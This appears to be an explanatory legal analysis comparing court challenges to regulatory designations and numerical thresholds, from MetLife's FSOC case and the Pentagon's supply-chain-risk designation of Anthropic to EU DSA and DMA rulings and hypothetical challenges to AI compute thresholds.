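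The last ground was that FSOC had refused to consider the cost of designation, which MetLife said would be billions of dollars. The judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court had faulted an environmental regulator for ignoring costs when it decided whether to regulate power plants. According to the law firm Dechert, which worked for a business group on MetLife's side, the logic is that an agency that ignores costs can't know whether a designation does more harm than good.

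The ruling on cost was probably the most likely to be reversed. Dodd-Frank lists ten factors that FSOC must consider, and the cost to the company is not one of them. FSOC may add others, but the Act calls these "risk-related". The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016. After the change of president, the two sides agreed to end the case, and the court dismissed the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court has decided whether any of the three grounds was correct.

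The ruling made designation more work but did not take away FSOC's power to designate. FSOC could have changed its guidance openly, estimated the losses and the costs, and designated MetLife again.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic restricts what the government and its contractors buy, but it doesn't restrict what the company may build. It resembles a safety designation in that an official applied a broadly worded standard to one named AI developer.

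US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He made two threats that are hard to reconcile: if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide the models.

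On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on X and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds almost every part of the designation unlawful:

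- **Definition.** The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.
- **Procedure.** Hegseth had to explain why milder measures would not work, and the record contained only a bare statement that they wouldn't. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. It came instead from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
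- **Evidence.** The whole justification was a four-page memo, which raised the possibility of hidden "backdoors" in Claude. The government later dropped most of that argument. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".
- **Constitution.** The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

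The government also conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his own powers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) agrees that officials can't end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But he thinks the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

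That case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had sometimes stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

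### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on procurement across the government |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice | The government had to give notice first and showed no urgency | Prompt notice, with a chance to respond afterwards, was enough |
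| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, a company that openly limits what its product does can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary licence terms could now count against a supplier. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying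 on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different threat.

But the wording can't fully explain the different outcomes, since both courts applied the same Constitution and reached opposite conclusions on free speech and fair procedure. They gave different weight to similar facts. Judge Lin looked closely at officials' public statements and at how little was in the record. She noted that one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more willing to trust the Pentagon's assessment of the danger.

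An appeals court ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain even though Anthropic won in California. The government had already appealed an earlier injunction in the California case to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending when Morse's article came out on 20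 November.

### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The Court still allows Congress to give an agency discretion, by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". Judges then check whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. They still defer to agencies on questions of fact.

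*Loper Bright* would probably not have changed the result for MetLife. FSOC lost because it abandoned its own guidance without saying so, and deference to its reading of the statute would not have fixed that. *Loper Bright* also did not prevent Anthropic's loss in Washington. The majority interpreted "manipulate" for itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, but chose a broad meaning and then deferred to the Pentagon on whether a risk existed.

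The decision makes the wording of a designation law more important. If Congress let an agency designate AI models that pose a "catastrophic risk" and said nothing more, judges would decide what the phrase covers. If Congress told the agency to define the phrase, as it told the federal cybersecurity agency to define who must report incidents, the agency would have more discretion. That discretion still needs limits, but the Supreme Court accepted fairly loose ones when it upheld emergency drug scheduling in *Touby*.

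Agencies may also find it harder to defend guidance on how to apply a numerical threshold. If a federal statute covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but didn't say whether failed training runs count, a federal court would now decide that question itself, unless Congress had let the agency choose the counting method. State courts interpret state laws under their own rules, so *Loper Bright* doesn't control how they would read the compute thresholds in California, New York or Illinois.

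### The line at 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks on online services. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission formally designates these services based on user count alone. If the EU's population changes by at least 5%, the Commission must adjust the threshold to keep it at 10% of the population.

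Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated the platform's share from the value of the other companies' sales, which gave about 30 million users.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this estimate because sales figures miss people who look at a partner's shoes and then buy Zalando's own, even though they have used the platform. The court agreed that Zalando's own sales were not a platform service. But because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen its partners' offers, the Commission could count every visitor. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments that the rules were disproportionate, unequal and too uncertain.

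Amazon argued that the threshold itself was unlawful for online shops, which it considered less risky to society than social networks. It also said the duties interfered with its freedom to do business and treated it unfairly. It didn't dispute its user numbers. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, finding that legislators have broad discretion in such matters and could reasonably conclude that a very large shop might expose many people to illegal goods. Amazon and Zalando both said they would appeal to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

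Two other companies, TikTok and Meta, won a narrower case about how the Commission counts users. The Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee, based partly on their user numbers. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had set out its counting method in the fee decisions instead of adopting it through a delegated act. The court didn't find the user numbers wrong, and it kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the procedural error.

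### ByteDance's failed rebuttal

TikTok met the numerical thresholds of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on powerful platforms, and the European Commission designated its owner, ByteDance, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper, arguing that most of its market value came from China, that TikTok was a challenger to larger rivals, and that many TikTok users also used other social networks.

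The General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024. It reasoned that the company's high global market value showed it had money to spend, regardless of where it earned it. It also found that TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU within a few years, even if it had started as a challenger. ByteDance's evidence did not cast doubt on the presumption with the high degree of plausibility required for a rebuttal.

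The court found that the Commission had made some mistakes in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but none that affected the outcome. FSOC's mistakes were fatal because its designation depended entirely on its reasoning, whereas the Commission could also rely on the numerical thresholds. ByteDance appealed, and the Commission's 2026 annual report on the DMA still listed the appeal as pending.

### How the challenges compare

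| Case | What the company attacked | Result | Time from designation to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | An 85% eligibility line, and FSOC's reasons | Lost on the line, won on the reasons | 15 months |
| Anthropic, California | Definition, procedure, evidence and motive | Won | 6 months |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Much the same, under another law | Lost; rehearing requested | Nearly 7 months |
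| ByteDance | Rejection of its rebuttal | Lost; appealed | 10 months |
| Zalando | Counting method and equal treatment | Lost | 28 months |
| Amazon | The threshold itself | Lost | Nearly 31 months |

Companies challenge a designation by attacking the official's reasons and evidence, and they challenge a threshold by attacking the measurement or claiming unequal treatment. Attacks on reasons have worked better. This fits the division of work between courts, legislators and agencies, since judges are used to checking whether an official followed the rules and explained a decision but are reluctant to say that a legislature should have chosen 60 million instead of 45 million.

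This comparison rests on only six rulings from two legal systems. The successful challenges to designations were all American, while the failed challenges to thresholds were mostly European, so some of the difference may come from the courts. The only American threshold in the table, the 85% line in MetLife's case, survived. The rulings also cover only cases where companies chose to sue. GE Capital sold assets instead, so nobody knows whether a court would have upheld its designation.

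By the time a court ruled in a case as slow as Amazon's, a developer would probably have replaced the disputed AI model several times, so a lot depends on whether the company must comply in the meantime. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March, within weeks of the lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. In Europe, a judge declined to suspend ByteDance's designation. Another let Amazon delay publishing an archive of its adverts, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision six months later.

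Legislators can also limit access to the courts. American export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, which may have given Anthropic another reason to negotiate in June.

### Challenging an AI designation

Suppose the European Commission designated a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold, because it was unusually good at running agents and had many business users. The developer could ask the General Court to annul the decision. It would probably argue that the Commission had misjudged the evidence, failed to give adequate reasons or denied it a fair hearing.

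A provider challenging a designation could also rely on the legal test, which requires the model to be equivalent to high-impact models in its capabilities or impact. A decision that went through the criteria in Annex XIII and then simply declared the model equivalent would have the same weakness as FSOC's decision on MetLife. The Commission would be safer if it compared the model with named frontier models on the same tests and explained how the result could lead to large-scale harm.

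The Commission would also have to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it hadn't, as authorities generally must under both EU and US law. But EU courts usually give the Commission considerable discretion in complex technical assessments, so a well-documented designation would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge.

A label under Executive Order 14409 would be harder to challenge. The order creates no enforceable rights, and the government could argue that a label in a voluntary programme has no legal effect for a court to review. On a similar question, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Hegseth's post on X as a final decision because contractors had good reason to obey it. A developer could argue that customers and agencies treat the NSA's label the same way, but it would need evidence.

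### Challenging a compute threshold

In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP could try to rebut the presumption, as ByteDance did. If the Commission rejected its arguments, the developer could challenge that decision and, like Amazon, attack the threshold in the same case. Amazon's defeat suggests that the courts would uphold the threshold. The AI Act's threshold is also easier to defend as proportionate than the DSA's fixed line, because developers can show that the presumption is wrong for their model.

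A developer would have a better chance of challenging how the Commission counts compute. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data for that model and two others. If the developer assigns a third of the data's compute to each model, the first model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If the Commission assigns all of it to the first model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Zalando's case suggests that a developer without good records could lose a dispute over how to divide the compute. But the Commission has explained its counting rules in non-binding guidelines, and after the ruling on supervisory fees, a developer might argue that a method with such consequences belongs in a delegated act.

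A developer would have little hope of persuading a US court to overturn a 10²⁶ threshold as arbitrary. When an economic law treats companies differently, federal courts ask only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for the distinction. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television rules, the Supreme Court accepted that any line will put some very similar cases on opposite sides. The link between compute and capability is imperfect, but easily strong enough to count as a rational reason.

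The duties attached to the threshold are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social networks report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. If it won, its model would still be above the threshold, but the developer would have fewer duties.

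If an official rather than a legislature changes a threshold, courts can examine the reasons, much as they do for a designation. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a challenger could argue that the Under Secretary had raised the compute threshold without considering improvements in algorithms. But the companies released from oversight would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show the specific, personal harm that federal courts require.
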